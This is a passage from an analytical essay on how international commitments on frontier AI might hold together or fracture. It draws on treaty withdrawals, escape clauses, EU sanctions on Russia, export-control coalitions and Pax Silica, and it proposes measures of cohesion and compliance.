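Brexit shows that a painful exit can discourage other countries from leaving. But a government leaving an AI declaration would not lose access to a market or have to negotiate its exit, so other countries would have no bad experience to learn from. They might instead see a rival release models faster and attract investment without a disaster, at least for the first few years.

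### The United States leaves the Paris Agreement, twice

Leaving the Paris Agreement, which lets countries choose their own targets, is nearly as easy. The US has left it twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and President Biden reversed it three months later. Trump began the second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026.

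No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement the first time, and none had followed the second time by the end of 2025. Nicaragua and Syria joined after Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017. Walter notes that the first withdrawal did not create strong popular pressure in other countries to leave.

Argentina comes closest to an exception. Its president, Javier Milei, shares many of Trump's views, and in November 2024, days after Trump's re-election, he called his delegation home from the UN climate conference. But Argentina stayed in the Paris Agreement at least through 2025. About two weeks after Trump ordered the US to leave the WHO, Argentina announced that it would leave too. The two presidents had similar complaints about the WHO's handling of COVID-19, so Argentina's decision reflected shared views as well as imitation.

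In surveys in the US and 25 other countries, Tingley and Tomz found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did so too (*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, 2014). People preferred to keep up their own country's effort and put pressure on countries that did less, through economic sanctions or public criticism. They were more willing to apply this pressure when the other country was breaking a treaty. These results suggest that voters elsewhere may not refuse to pay for climate policy just because the world's largest economy has stopped cooperating.

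Other experiments suggest that people do care how many countries take part. In 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the US to choose between imaginary climate agreements, and found more support for those with more members. The two results can both be true, since people may prefer a larger agreement when offered a choice, yet see no reason to abandon their own country's policies because one country has left.

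Counting withdrawals also misses some contagion, because a government can stay in the Paris Agreement and do less. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties submitted their new climate targets by the February 2025 deadline, and the EU, China and India were among those that missed it. The American withdrawal is unlikely to be the main reason, because Trump had returned to office only three weeks earlier and countries had also been late in the previous round. Still, a reluctant government may find it easier to delay when the US is not questioning it.

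Voters may reason differently about frontier AI than about climate. A country that cuts its emissions alone bears the cost, but it still reduces climate damage a little and may get cleaner air. If it holds back its AI developers alone, it may fall behind a rival without making anyone safer. The American voters who want to keep the lead even at some risk would presumably want their government to abandon restraint as soon as China did. Support for restraint between rivals is therefore likely to depend more on what other countries do than support for climate policy does, although support for testing a country's own models could be as steady as support for climate policy.

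### Five countries leave the landmine convention

The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states belonged to it in early 2025. On 18 March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave, and Finland announced two weeks later that it also intended to leave. All five had sent formal notice by late August, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

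All five countries that left the convention border Russia. The ministers cited the military threat from Russia, which had never joined the convention and used mines heavily in Ukraine. No member far from Russia's borders left with them. Ukraine tried to suspend the convention in July 2025, although the treaty does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal. A common cause would produce this pattern, with exits among the countries exposed to the threat and hardly any elsewhere.

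Norway also borders Russia but, unlike the other exposed states, it stayed in the convention, and its foreign minister publicly regretted Finland's decision to leave. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, and leaving would have been more embarrassing for Norway because it had hosted the conference that adopted the convention.

The timing suggests that the governments also influenced each other. None of the five left in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They then all decided to leave within months of each other, four of them after a joint recommendation, so none had to be the only European country bringing back a weapon that most of its allies had banned. The threat from Russia probably explains why they wanted to leave, and coordination explains why they all did so in 2025.

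Their domestic politics were unusually simple. Finland's parliament approved the exit by 157 votes to 18, and Estonia's by 81 to 1. Few voters wanted to keep a mine ban that seemed to weaken the country's defence, so governments had far more to lose by staying than by leaving. Quietly breaking the ban would not have helped them, since mines deter an invader only if the invader knows about them.

The landmine convention still covers most of the world's countries. It worked without the US, China and Russia from the beginning, because a country that clears its own mines protects its own people whatever the major powers do. A limit on frontier AI offers much less protection if the countries with the leading developers do not join.

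Several countries could also leave an agreement together because a similar shock hits each of them. Suppose the US and China had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release, and both armed forces then decided that a new generation of models was vital in war. Generals in each country would ask for an end to the tests, and both governments might leave within weeks. Because each had left to meet its own military's demands, one country's return would not be enough to bring back the other. An American return might bring China back if China had left only because the US did.

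## What keeps unequal groups together

A joint commitment is usually most at risk from the member that finds it hardest to keep. The other members can make compliance easier for that member, let it suspend the duty for a time, agree to reconsider the commitment on a fixed date, or make it worse off if it leaves. Governments have used all of these methods in trade, sanctions and export controls, often several at once.

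### How each device changes the decision

In the five-member example, the most exposed government left because its burden had risen to 6 while staying was worth 5. An *exemption* or *compensation* lowers that burden, and lowering it by one unit was enough to keep all five members in. Compensation leaves the duty intact, whereas an exemption removes part of what the group set out to do.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines an *escape clause* as any provision that lets a country suspend its concessions without violating or ending the agreement. A vulnerable government can then pause its commitments in a bad year instead of leaving permanently.

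*Expiry with renewal* limits how long a government can be bound by a bad agreement, so a government may join even if it fears that its burden will grow. A *penalty for leaving* keeps the exposed government in if the penalty is above 1 point, which is what that government loses by staying. But it would still be better off without the duty, so it might stay in and stop carrying the duty out.

### The price of an escape

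Rosendorff and Milner modelled two countries that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, pressure from domestic companies may rise unexpectedly. A government under severe pressure can raise its barriers for that period if it accepts a penalty, then return to the agreement without damaging its reputation. The other country tolerates this because it may need the same relief later.

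Governments may suspend their duties too often if the fee for doing so is too low, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government normally loses 3 points a year by complying and gains 5 from membership of a five-country group. In a bad year, complying takes 6 points instead of 3. If the government suspends its own duty, it still gains 4 points from the other members' compliance, minus the fee. With a fee below 2, suspending is better than complying even in a normal year, so the government never complies. With a fee above 4, it prefers to leave when a bad year comes. With a fee between 2 and 4, it complies in normal years, suspends in bad ones and stays a member throughout.

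Trade rules give some support to this reasoning. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters' countries or accept retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They took action against "dumping", or unfairly cheap imports, more than 2,000 times after 1970, because doing so required no compensation. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two procedures deal with different complaints. But the negotiators who set up the World Trade Organization evidently thought that having to compensate or face retaliation discouraged governments from using the escape clause, because they abolished the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape.

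Rosendorff and Milner solved their model only for identical countries, but they expect governments to differ in the penalty they want for using an escape clause. A government that special interests can easily capture would want a low penalty, and one that can absorb shocks would want a high one. Members of a group with unequal burdens would therefore disagree about the penalty from the start.

Their model also assumes that shocks hit the two countries independently, though they say shared shocks would not change the main result. Shared shocks could matter more in a larger group. If an expensive AI rule took effect everywhere at once, several governments might suspend it together, and those that still complied would get little in return.

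Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses. Some allow withdrawal after a notice period, and some run for a fixed time. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, where the most interested group is often the military, which can take part in the negotiations. Frontier AI is closer to trade in this respect, because companies and investors have so much at stake. But suspending a limit on AI development for a year could give a country a lasting lead, which a year of extra tariffs seldom does.

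### Fixed terms

Governments often set an end date for their agreements. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that a fixed term protects them against changes they cannot foresee. In a random sample of agreements, she found that fixed terms were more common when the future was more uncertain and governments were more averse to risk, and less common when such terms were burdensome. According to her later book, *The Continent of International Law*, more than 80% of economic agreements have a fixed term, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

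A fixed term shifts the burden of acting from governments that want to leave an agreement to those that want to keep it. A government leaving a permanent agreement must announce its exit and take the blame, whereas supporters of an expiring agreement must win a new vote. If renewal requires unanimity, one dissatisfied government can end the commitment for everyone, which gives it more bargaining power than a right to leave would. If a majority can renew the agreement, that government loses its veto and may want a right to leave instead.

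Rosendorff and Milner consider renegotiating a whole agreement much more burdensome, and less likely to succeed, than using an escape clause. Their point is weaker when technology changes quickly, because an AI rule written for one year's models may need rewriting two years later even if no government is under pressure.

### The right to leave

In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that clauses letting members formally leave are more common where a member can be outvoted. Such clauses exist in 41% of organizations that require unanimity, 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state, and 77% of those with weighted votes. The figures come from 264 organizations, which their working paper, *Insuring the weak*, classifies by voting rule.

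They explain the pattern with a model of powerful and weak members. Suppose a weak state gains 3 points from an organization's original policies and would lose 2 points by breaking away unlawfully. If it has neither a veto nor a right to leave, the powerful members can later impose a policy that makes it lose up to 5 points, because leaving would be no better. The weak state would then be 2 points worse off than if it had never joined, so it refuses to join. A right to leave freely limits the loss from a new policy to 3 points, and a veto lets the state keep everything it gained.

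The association may have other causes. Several organizations with weighted votes are lenders, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which differ from other bodies in many ways. But the model explains why a penalty for leaving may keep existing members in while discouraging new ones from joining, especially if they expect to be outvoted.

Daßler and colleagues propose special penalties for powerful members that leave, because their exit does the most damage. Getting those members to agree is difficult. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* points out that a state expecting to become more powerful gives up future opportunities if it accepts severe consequences for leaving. A Chinese government that expected to catch up with the US in AI would therefore have a reason to refuse such penalties, and so would an American government that wanted to remain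 free to act as it chose.

### Why EU sanctions on Russia survived

The EU imposed economic sanctions on Russia in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and supported separatists in eastern Ukraine. The sanctions restricted arms sales, exports of oil technology and Russian banks' access to capital. They would lapse unless every member state agreed to renew them, normally every six months. Greek, Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian leaders criticized them in public, but for six years all the governments kept renewing them without weakening them.

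Portela and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus against all odds*, explain this with Putnam's idea of win-sets. They interviewed officials and compared Poland, which wanted tough sanctions, with Spain, which wanted good relations with Russia. In each country they looked for a domestic group that disagreed with the prevailing opinion and might make the government more flexible.

In Poland, that group was business. Polish exports to Russia fell by nearly $3 billion, and fruit growers suffered when Russia banned European food in retaliation. Their complaints discouraged the government from insisting on harsher measures. In a 2015 poll, only about 10% of people in Spain wanted to keep the sanctions. But the main parties accepted them, partly because Spain has separatist movements of its own and they did not want to condone the annexation of Crimea. Few Spanish voters cared much about the issue,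 and Russia bought less than 1% of Spain's exports by 2019.

The Spanish half of this explanation matters more, because Poland would almost certainly have voted for renewal whatever its fruit growers thought. Without renewal, the sanctions would have ended, which was the worst outcome for Poland. The growers' complaints help explain why the EU didn't toughen the sanctions. But Portela and colleagues describe the Spanish evidence as only limited support for their hypothesis.

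The procedure also helped. National leaders decided on renewal themselves, after the German chancellor and French president had reported on whether Russia was carrying out the Minsk ceasefire agreements. Usually there was no real debate, and one diplomat said the consensus depended on avoiding one. Leaders could still complain in public to satisfy critics at home, and the loudest complaints tended to come from countries that had lost the least.

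### Exemptions since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led the EU to adopt much more expensive sanctions. To overcome Hungary's opposition to an oil embargo, the EU exempted oil that arrived by pipeline, which also helped Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Germany and Poland promised to stop using pipeline oil anyway, so the embargo still covered about 90% of the Russian oil that the EU had been buying. The exemption kept in the members for which a full embargo would have been most expensive, and it weakened the embargo fairly little because those members bought only a small share of the oil.

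Hungary then used its vote to seek more concessions. It repeatedly threatened to block the renewal of sanctions on Russia, and in 2025 it got Russia's sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, removed from the sanctions list, though the EU later put him back. When Hungary and Slovakia vetoed sanctions on Georgian officials, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania imposed their own, according to Kharon's *EU renews sanctions on Russia despite Hungary's veto threat*. In December 2025, a qualified majority of EU states used a different legal power to keep Russia's central bank reserves frozen indefinitely. The freeze no longer had to be renewed every six months, so Hungary could not end it by refusing to renew.

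Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, later lost office, but the bargaining continued without him. *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (Liboreiro and Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the July 2026 talks on the twenty-first sanctions package. Greece, which has the world's largest merchant fleet, used its veto to reopen a ban on shipping Russian liquefied natural gas. Under certain conditions, its ships may carry the gas to customers outside the EU after the ban starts on 1 January 2027. Bulgaria got two names removed from the proposed list, including that of the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. Portugal and Germany blocked restrictions on Russian fish, and France and Italy weakened an entry ban on Russian soldiers.

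Hungary's obstruction had apparently hidden the reluctance of members with lower costs, who could stay quiet as long as Hungary was certain to object. This complicates the five-member example, where relief for the most exposed government solves the problem, because in real negotiations other members notice the relief and ask for their own.

Public opinion doesn't explain well which governments demanded the most. FREE Policy Briefs' *European sanctions policy* measured how strongly people's opinion of the sanctions depended on their political leaning in October 2024. The link was about as strong in France (0.16) as in Greece (0.15), and weaker in Sweden (0.05). Yet Greece held up the whole package over shipping, while France did not. The shipping company Dynagas had lobbied for the exemption with almost the same arguments as the Greek government.

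Momtaz (2026), in *Taking the Pulse*, asked seven experts whether the weakened EU sanctions package against Russia was better than none. Most said it was. Monika Sus of the Polish Academy of Sciences thought the EU might otherwise have failed to agree on anything. Ulrich Speck of the Hudson Institute saw a case for skipping the package, because public disunity could help Russia more than the sanctions hurt it. But he thought breaking the EU's routine of regular packages would be worse. Maria Shagina, a sanctions specialist, warned against mistaking the number of packages for effectiveness.

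By late 2026, the coalition was still adding sanctions. On 16 November it approved 145 new listings, according to UNN's *The EU has approved new sanctions against Russia* (2026). A week later the Commission proposed a twenty-second package, which would cut about 60 more banks off from SWIFT, the international payment messaging network. Eska's *22. pakiet sankcji wobec Rosji* notes that governments can negotiate each measure separately. That makes agreement easier, but it also gives each government a chance to remove the part it dislikes.

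### When sanctions coalitions hold

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) compared about a hundred sanctions cases and found that other countries cooperated more when the leading country bore substantial costs itself and when an international organization had called for the sanctions. Bearing those costs shows that the leading country means to continue, and the organization's call gives other countries more to lose by refusing.

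The Falklands war of 1982 is one of Martin's case studies. The European Community banned imports from Argentina for one month to support Britain, and the fixed term persuaded hesitant governments to act quickly. When the month ended, two of them, Italy and Ireland, did not renew the ban. Italy had close ties to Argentina, and Ireland objected to Britain's use of force. Martin attributes the other members' continued cooperation partly to the Community's budget negotiations, in which Britain had concessions to offer.

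Her findings pose a problem for frontier AI. The US could make a testing rule credible by accepting it despite having a lot to give up, and other countries would then have a good reason to follow. Canada or Norway can lead such an effort, but neither has much to give up, so its acceptance of the rule would do little to make the rule credible.

### CoCom

The US, most other NATO members and Japan restricted sales of sensitive technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which operated from 1950 to 1994. It had no founding treaty and made decisions unanimously. Western Europe generally had more trade with the Soviet bloc to lose than the US did.

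A CoCom member could ask for an exception to sell a restricted product, and any other member could object. In the 1970s the US used this procedure the most, which made it hard to refuse exceptions to anyone else. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington adopted a policy of no exceptions for important sales to the Soviet Union, which made exceptions harder to get.

A 1951 law also allowed the US to stop aid to countries that sold banned goods, but presidents regularly waived this penalty because cutting off an ally would have hurt the alliance more than the sale did. In 1957, Britain abandoned the extra restrictions on trade with China, and most other members followed. CoCom survived because these members dropped only the restrictions they disliked most. Thirty years later, after Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg had helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine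 propellers, the US Congress punished the companies instead of their countries. Punishing companies was a more credible threat, and Japan tightened its controls.

CoCom's members closed it after the Cold War, when they no longer agreed on whom to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and leaves decisions on individual sales to each government. The arrangement requires unanimity and has no exit clause, which fits the pattern Daßler and colleagues found.

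### Dutch and Japanese chip controls

In October 2022, the US restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers lost business, while ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could still sell many of their machines. In January 2023, the three governments reached an understanding but did not publish its text. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September, the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips.

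The US had accepted costs first, consistent with Martin's findings, and it could also penalize a refusal. It claims authority over some foreign machines that contain American technology, so if the Dutch had refused, it might have controlled ASML's sales itself. When Washington extended these rules to more foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with suitable controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. This exemption rewarded governments for carrying out their duty, whereas Hungary's had released it from part of its duty.

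The arrangement was easy to keep at first, however. ASML's sales to China rose in 2023 and 2024, partly because Chinese companies stocked up on machines they could still buy. The Dutch government did not have to defend a sharp fall in sales during those years, so its early compliance is weak evidence of how it would behave if sales did fall sharply.

### Does Pax Silica bind its members?

The US launched Pax Silica, its programme for securing AI supply chains, in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 24 members. On 15 November, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the US, Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. According to Anews, the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

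The signatories call protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" in the declaration published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). This covers the materials, knowledge and machines behind AI, as well as infrastructure such as ports, energy and communications. The declaration has no deadlines, penalties, exit clause or renewal date. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that it also has no common list of controlled technologies or binding export restrictions, and that some EU governments already fear it will limit their freedom to regulate. Five proposed working groups are meant to work out the practical details. At the signing, officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

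In principle, access to supply chains should bind members more firmly than a safety pledge. A government that abandons its own model testing still benefits from the lower risk if other countries test theirs, but members can refuse to share supply chains with a country that leaves. Helberg has promised members one benefit they would lose by leaving, Pax Pass, which would speed up their shipments of AI goods through Panama (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). Companies that used it would have a reason to lobby against leaving, whereas few companies lose anything when a government ignores a declaration on catastrophic risk.

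So far, nobody has made access depend on keeping a promise. Pax Silica's members can also belong to China's rival organization. Only Kazakhstan did so in August, AI Central reported, and the two bodies' rules do not formally conflict. The small overlap may mean that Pax Silica keeps its members out of China's organization, but allies such as Japan and Australia would probably have stayed out anyway.

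Dependence on the US can also push partners away. After the US suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, Pax Silica membership looked less like a guarantee of supply. In early December, eight European companies, including ASML, Mistral and Siemens, announced joint projects to speed up Europe's own AI development. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the US and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)).

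Even a group that holds together would not necessarily make AI safer. Helberg has said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", and one of the working groups is about "pro-innovation" policy. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and September's Call for Control, which asked for mandatory testing. If Washington made access conditional on light regulation, these countries would find the Call harder to keep, because they could lose the benefits that held them in Pax Silica.

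### Applying the devices to frontier AI

Governments have discussed duties to report serious incidents and to test frontier models before release. The same devices could work for both duties, in different forms.

| Device | Reporting serious incidents | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Confidential handling of company secrets | Shared testing costs; one test that all members accept |
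| Escape clause | A short delay for technical details | Release to a limited group of users, with full tests to follow |
| Expiry with renewal | The definition of a serious incident lapses every two years | The thresholds for testing lapse every two years |
| Penalty for leaving | Loss of access to other members' reports | Members no longer accept the country's tests |

Accepting each other's tests looks the most promising, because it could both compensate the member that gives up the most and penalize it for leaving. An American developer would need only one test to sell in every member country. If the US left, its developers might need several, which would give them a reason to complain to Congress. This works only if the other members require tests themselves and their markets are valuable enough that developers would take those tests to sell there.

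Losing access to incident reports is a weaker penalty. Most leading developers are American, so the US would probably supply more reports than it received and would lose little by leaving. Canada would lose much more, but the group has less reason to worry about Canada. Warning systems between rivals may also take time to start working. American and Chinese officials discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents in September, but it was not operational by mid-November, according to VOA (2026).

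An escape clause for incident reports should be narrow. A government will most want to suspend the duty to report just after an embarrassing incident, which is when the other members need the warning. It might reasonably hold back technical details for a few days while engineers repair a flaw, but the clause should not cover the first notice. An escape clause for testing should cover only releases that a developer can reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if later tests go badly, but nobody can recall published weights, so an emergency release should not include them.

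It would be safer to apply the expiry date only to the technical details and make the duty permanent. If members failed to agree on new thresholds, the old ones would stay in force until replaced, so no government could end testing by refusing to vote. But a government that can be outvoted on the thresholds will probably ask for a right to leave.

Some exemptions would do little harm. Small models, or companies far behind the frontier, could be exempt from testing, just as pipeline oil was exempt from the embargo. The oil exemption left out about a tenth of the trade, but an exemption for the US would defeat the purpose because it would leave out most frontier models. An exemption for models that companies use only internally could be nearly as damaging, even if every country joined. A reporting rule with that exemption would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved unreleased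 models.

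## How to measure a fracture

To tell whether an exemption or an escape clause has kept a group together, researchers need to measure the group's cohesion before and after. Each part of cohesion (staying in, complying and defending the same position) needs its own measure. Cost dispersion must also be measured separately from cohesion. Otherwise a researcher may conclude that a government had high costs because it left, and then use those costs to explain why it left.

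| Question | Indicator | Formula | Data | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is still in? | Retention | Members still in ÷ members at the start | Treaty registers, membership lists | Counts every member equally |
| | Signature overlap | Signatories of both texts ÷ signatories of either | Published texts | Compares texts on different subjects |
| Who complies? | Compliance score | Average of scores of −1, 0 and +1 | Laws, budgets, official reports | Easy promises score well |
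| Who says the same thing? | Agreement index | (Largest bloc − half of all other votes) ÷ all votes | Votes and statements | Ignores what the largest bloc wants |
| | Distance between two governments | Difference in estimated positions, or similarity corrected for chance | UN votes, signatures | Votes on other subjects stand in for views on AI |
| How unequal are the costs? | Cost dispersion | Standard deviation ÷ average | Survey experiments, lobbying records, industry statistics | Costs have no common unit |

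### Who is still in?

Retention, the share of members that stay, is the simplest of these measures. If the US left the ten-member network of AI institutes, retention would fall only from 1 to 0.9. If members were weighted by computing power, it would fall to 0.12 or less, because the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's largest systems and the other nine members together have at most 10%.

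Weighting, however, can hide the positions of less powerful countries. In *Choice or Circumstance?*, Häge (2011) examined a measure of foreign policy similarity that weights countries by their material power, and found that the five largest powers of 1985 contributed more than half of the result. Most information about the other countries was effectively lost. For frontier AI, it makes sense to publish both weighted and unweighted figures, since the unweighted figure shows how many governments still support a commitment and the weighted one shows how much of the technology it still covers.

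Most AI declarations have no membership from which a government could formally withdraw, so researchers may have to compare lists of signatories instead of counting withdrawals. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists nine states that signed the November 2026 declaration on AI safety and security in Paris, and Tulsa Today lists ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration. Only Japan and Britain are on both lists. Together the lists contain 17 states, so the overlap is 2/17, or 0.12.

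That figure depends heavily on which countries are counted as signatories. The shorter press list of Paris signatories leaves out Japan and Britain, which would reduce the overlap to zero. If Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands sign the San Francisco text, it rises to 3/19, or 0.16. Anews reported that the American official in charge expected them to sign.

More importantly, the low overlap between the signatories of the Paris and San Francisco texts is not a fracture, because the Paris text is about AI safety and the San Francisco text is about supply chains. Neither replaces the other, and no government gave up an earlier promise by signing only one. Even two texts on the same subject can have a low overlap. The September Call for Control and the November declaration from Paris share 5 of 24 states, an overlap of 0.21, largely because different governments organized them and invited different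 people. The overlap could not have exceeded 0.45, because one list has nine states and the other has 20.

Overlap is more informative when one text follows another in the same series. About 60 states endorsed the 2024 blueprint on military AI, and 35 signed the 2026 text. Even if all 35 had endorsed the blueprint, the overlap would be only 0.58. This is consistent with a fall in support, although the 2026 text was also more demanding.

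### Who complies?

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has published compliance reports since 1996. Its analysts give each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. They convert an average score to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so +0.5 becomes 75%.

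The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the latest scores, which cover 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. In the two that concern AI, members promised to keep investing in programmes that help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI, and to use AI in energy systems and supply chains.

| Member | AI for smaller companies | AI in energy | Average of all 20 commitments |
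|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +0.90 |
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +0.85 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +0.55 |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | +0.55 |
| France | +1 | +1 | +0.45 |
| United States | 0 | +1 | +0.45 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Average | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.61 |

Both AI commitments score 88%, compared with 80% for all 20 commitments. But an average can obscure what the most important member did. The 88% corresponds to an average of +0.75 across eight members, six of which complied fully and two partly. The average would be the same if seven had complied fully and one had done the opposite of what it promised. If that one were the US, a rule on testing frontier models would be seriously weakened.

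Small changes in these scores mean little. Only the US average fell between the interim report, which ran to December 2025, and the final report, which ran to 1 June 2026. It went from +0.50 to +0.45, a net change of one step on one commitment. Most other members' averages rose, and the score for helping smaller companies adopt AI rose from +0.50 to +0.75, no doubt partly because governments had five more months to act. A low score soon after a summit may mean only that a government is late.

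Comparing years is even riskier. The average final score was +0.91 for the 2023 summit, +0.83 for 2024 and +0.61 for 2025. The fall may reflect harder commitments rather than a less cohesive group, because the analysts select a different set each year. They are also volunteers working from public information, and they can revise a score when new material appears.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that G7 members complied with AI commitments at an average of 92%, well above the all-time average of 78% for all subjects. He concludes that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". This goes too far. His average covers four of the 32 AI commitments that he counts for the summits from 2018 to 2023:

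| Summit | Subject of the commitment assessed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training and reskilling workers | 75% |
| 2019 | Exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| 2021 | Rallying partners around an open, human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| 2023 | One of six commitments on trustworthy and generative AI | 100% |

The first three require nothing of frontier developers, so they are the kind of promise that Downs and colleagues would expect governments to keep. The AI commitment in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) is about AI in the workplace. The result also depends on which commitments are counted. *G7 France* puts average compliance at 74% for 22 commitments on digital subjects, a little below the G7's usual level.

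Researchers would need a new set of scores to measure compliance on frontier AI. They could break each commitment into factual questions, such as whether a government has published a risk threshold, whether its law requires tests, and whether anyone has enforced that law. Two people would score every government separately and publish how often they disagreed. Researchers would also need to rate the depth of each commitment separately from compliance, because a single score could make a shallow promise kept in full look the same as a deep one kept in part.

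### Trackers of AI summit promises

So far, companies' promises have been tracked better than governments'. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. METR's later *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. That leaves 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60%, with a full framework.

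The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, used a stricter test. In February 2025, as the promise fell due, it found that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of it, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta is also one of METR's 12. The two assessments were made at different times and measured different things. METR counted published documents, while the Midas Project compared what companies had done with each part of the promise.

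Neither tracker shows whether governments kept their own promises from Seoul. After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 150 partners in industry, research and civil society, pledged in *Building Momentum* to track the results of the commitments from all four summits. In July, it announced a Global AI Progress Hub that will follow actions from international summits, but the public will not have access until spring 2027 (Partnership on AI, 2026). The hub relies on organizations to document their own work, so they could leave out failures, though an annual report is supposed to assess the evidence independently.

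No public tracker seems to have scored governments on the Bletchley or Seoul commitments yet. The G7 scores come closest, but they cover different promises and leave out most of the signatories.

### Who says the same thing?

Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland devised an *agreement index* for votes with three options: yes, no and abstain. Hix and Noury (2008), in *After Enlargement*, used it to compare how united party groups and national delegations were in the European Parliament. With *Y*, *N* and *A* for the three totals, the formula is:

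agreement = [max(*Y*, *N*, *A*) − ½ × (all other votes)] ÷ (*Y* + *N* + *A*)

Suppose 20 states vote on a proposal to require tests of frontier models. If 18 vote yes, one votes no and one abstains, the index is (18 − 1)/20, or 0.85. If the vote is 12 to 5 with 3 abstentions, it is (12 − 4)/20, or 0.40. A unanimous vote gives 1 and an even three-way split gives 0. An even split between yes and no gives 0.25, because the index treats a group with three camps as more divided than a group with two.

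Applying this index to declarations takes some care. At the military AI summit in Spain, 35 states signed and 50 did not, which gives an index of 0.38. But the non-signatories are the largest bloc, so the index would rise if more signatories dropped out. A state may also not sign because it opposes the declaration, is indifferent to it or has a slow foreign ministry. A researcher should therefore publish whether the majority signed alongside the index, and count a state as opposed only if it has given a reason.

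To compare governments over many years, political scientists often use votes in the UN General Assembly. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, estimated an *ideal point* for each state from 1946 to 2012, meaning its position on a line that reflects attitudes to the US-led liberal order. In a simple model of this type, a state's leaning on a resolution is

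leaning = *β* × *θ* + chance

where *θ* is the state's ideal point and *β* shows how strongly the resolution divides the two ends of the line. The state votes yes if its leaning is on one side of a cut-off, no if it is beyond another, and abstains in between. The computer searches for the positions that best fit all the votes. The distance between two governments is then the difference between their ideal points.

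Counting matching votes can mislead because the agenda changes. If the Assembly votes on more divisive resolutions one year, two governments will disagree more often even if neither has changed its mind. Bailey and colleagues used information about the content of resolutions to make positions comparable from year to year.

Ideal points place governments on a single line, which could hide disagreements over AI. A government could support American positions on Ukraine and trade but still want an international regulator for AI, and its ideal point would barely change. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, looked for a second dimension, but views on frontier AI might not follow that one either.

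UN voting records also leave out decisions adopted by consensus, such as the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. According to *Consensus decisions and similarity measures in international organisations*, ignoring these decisions is misleading because the share of resolutions that go to a vote changes considerably over time. A year in which most resolutions passed by consensus could look like a year of conflict if only the few votes were counted.

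### Correcting for chance

Häge's own subject was a popular similarity measure called *S*. For choices with two options, such as signing or not signing, it is:

*S* = 1 − 2 × (share of choices on which the two states differ)

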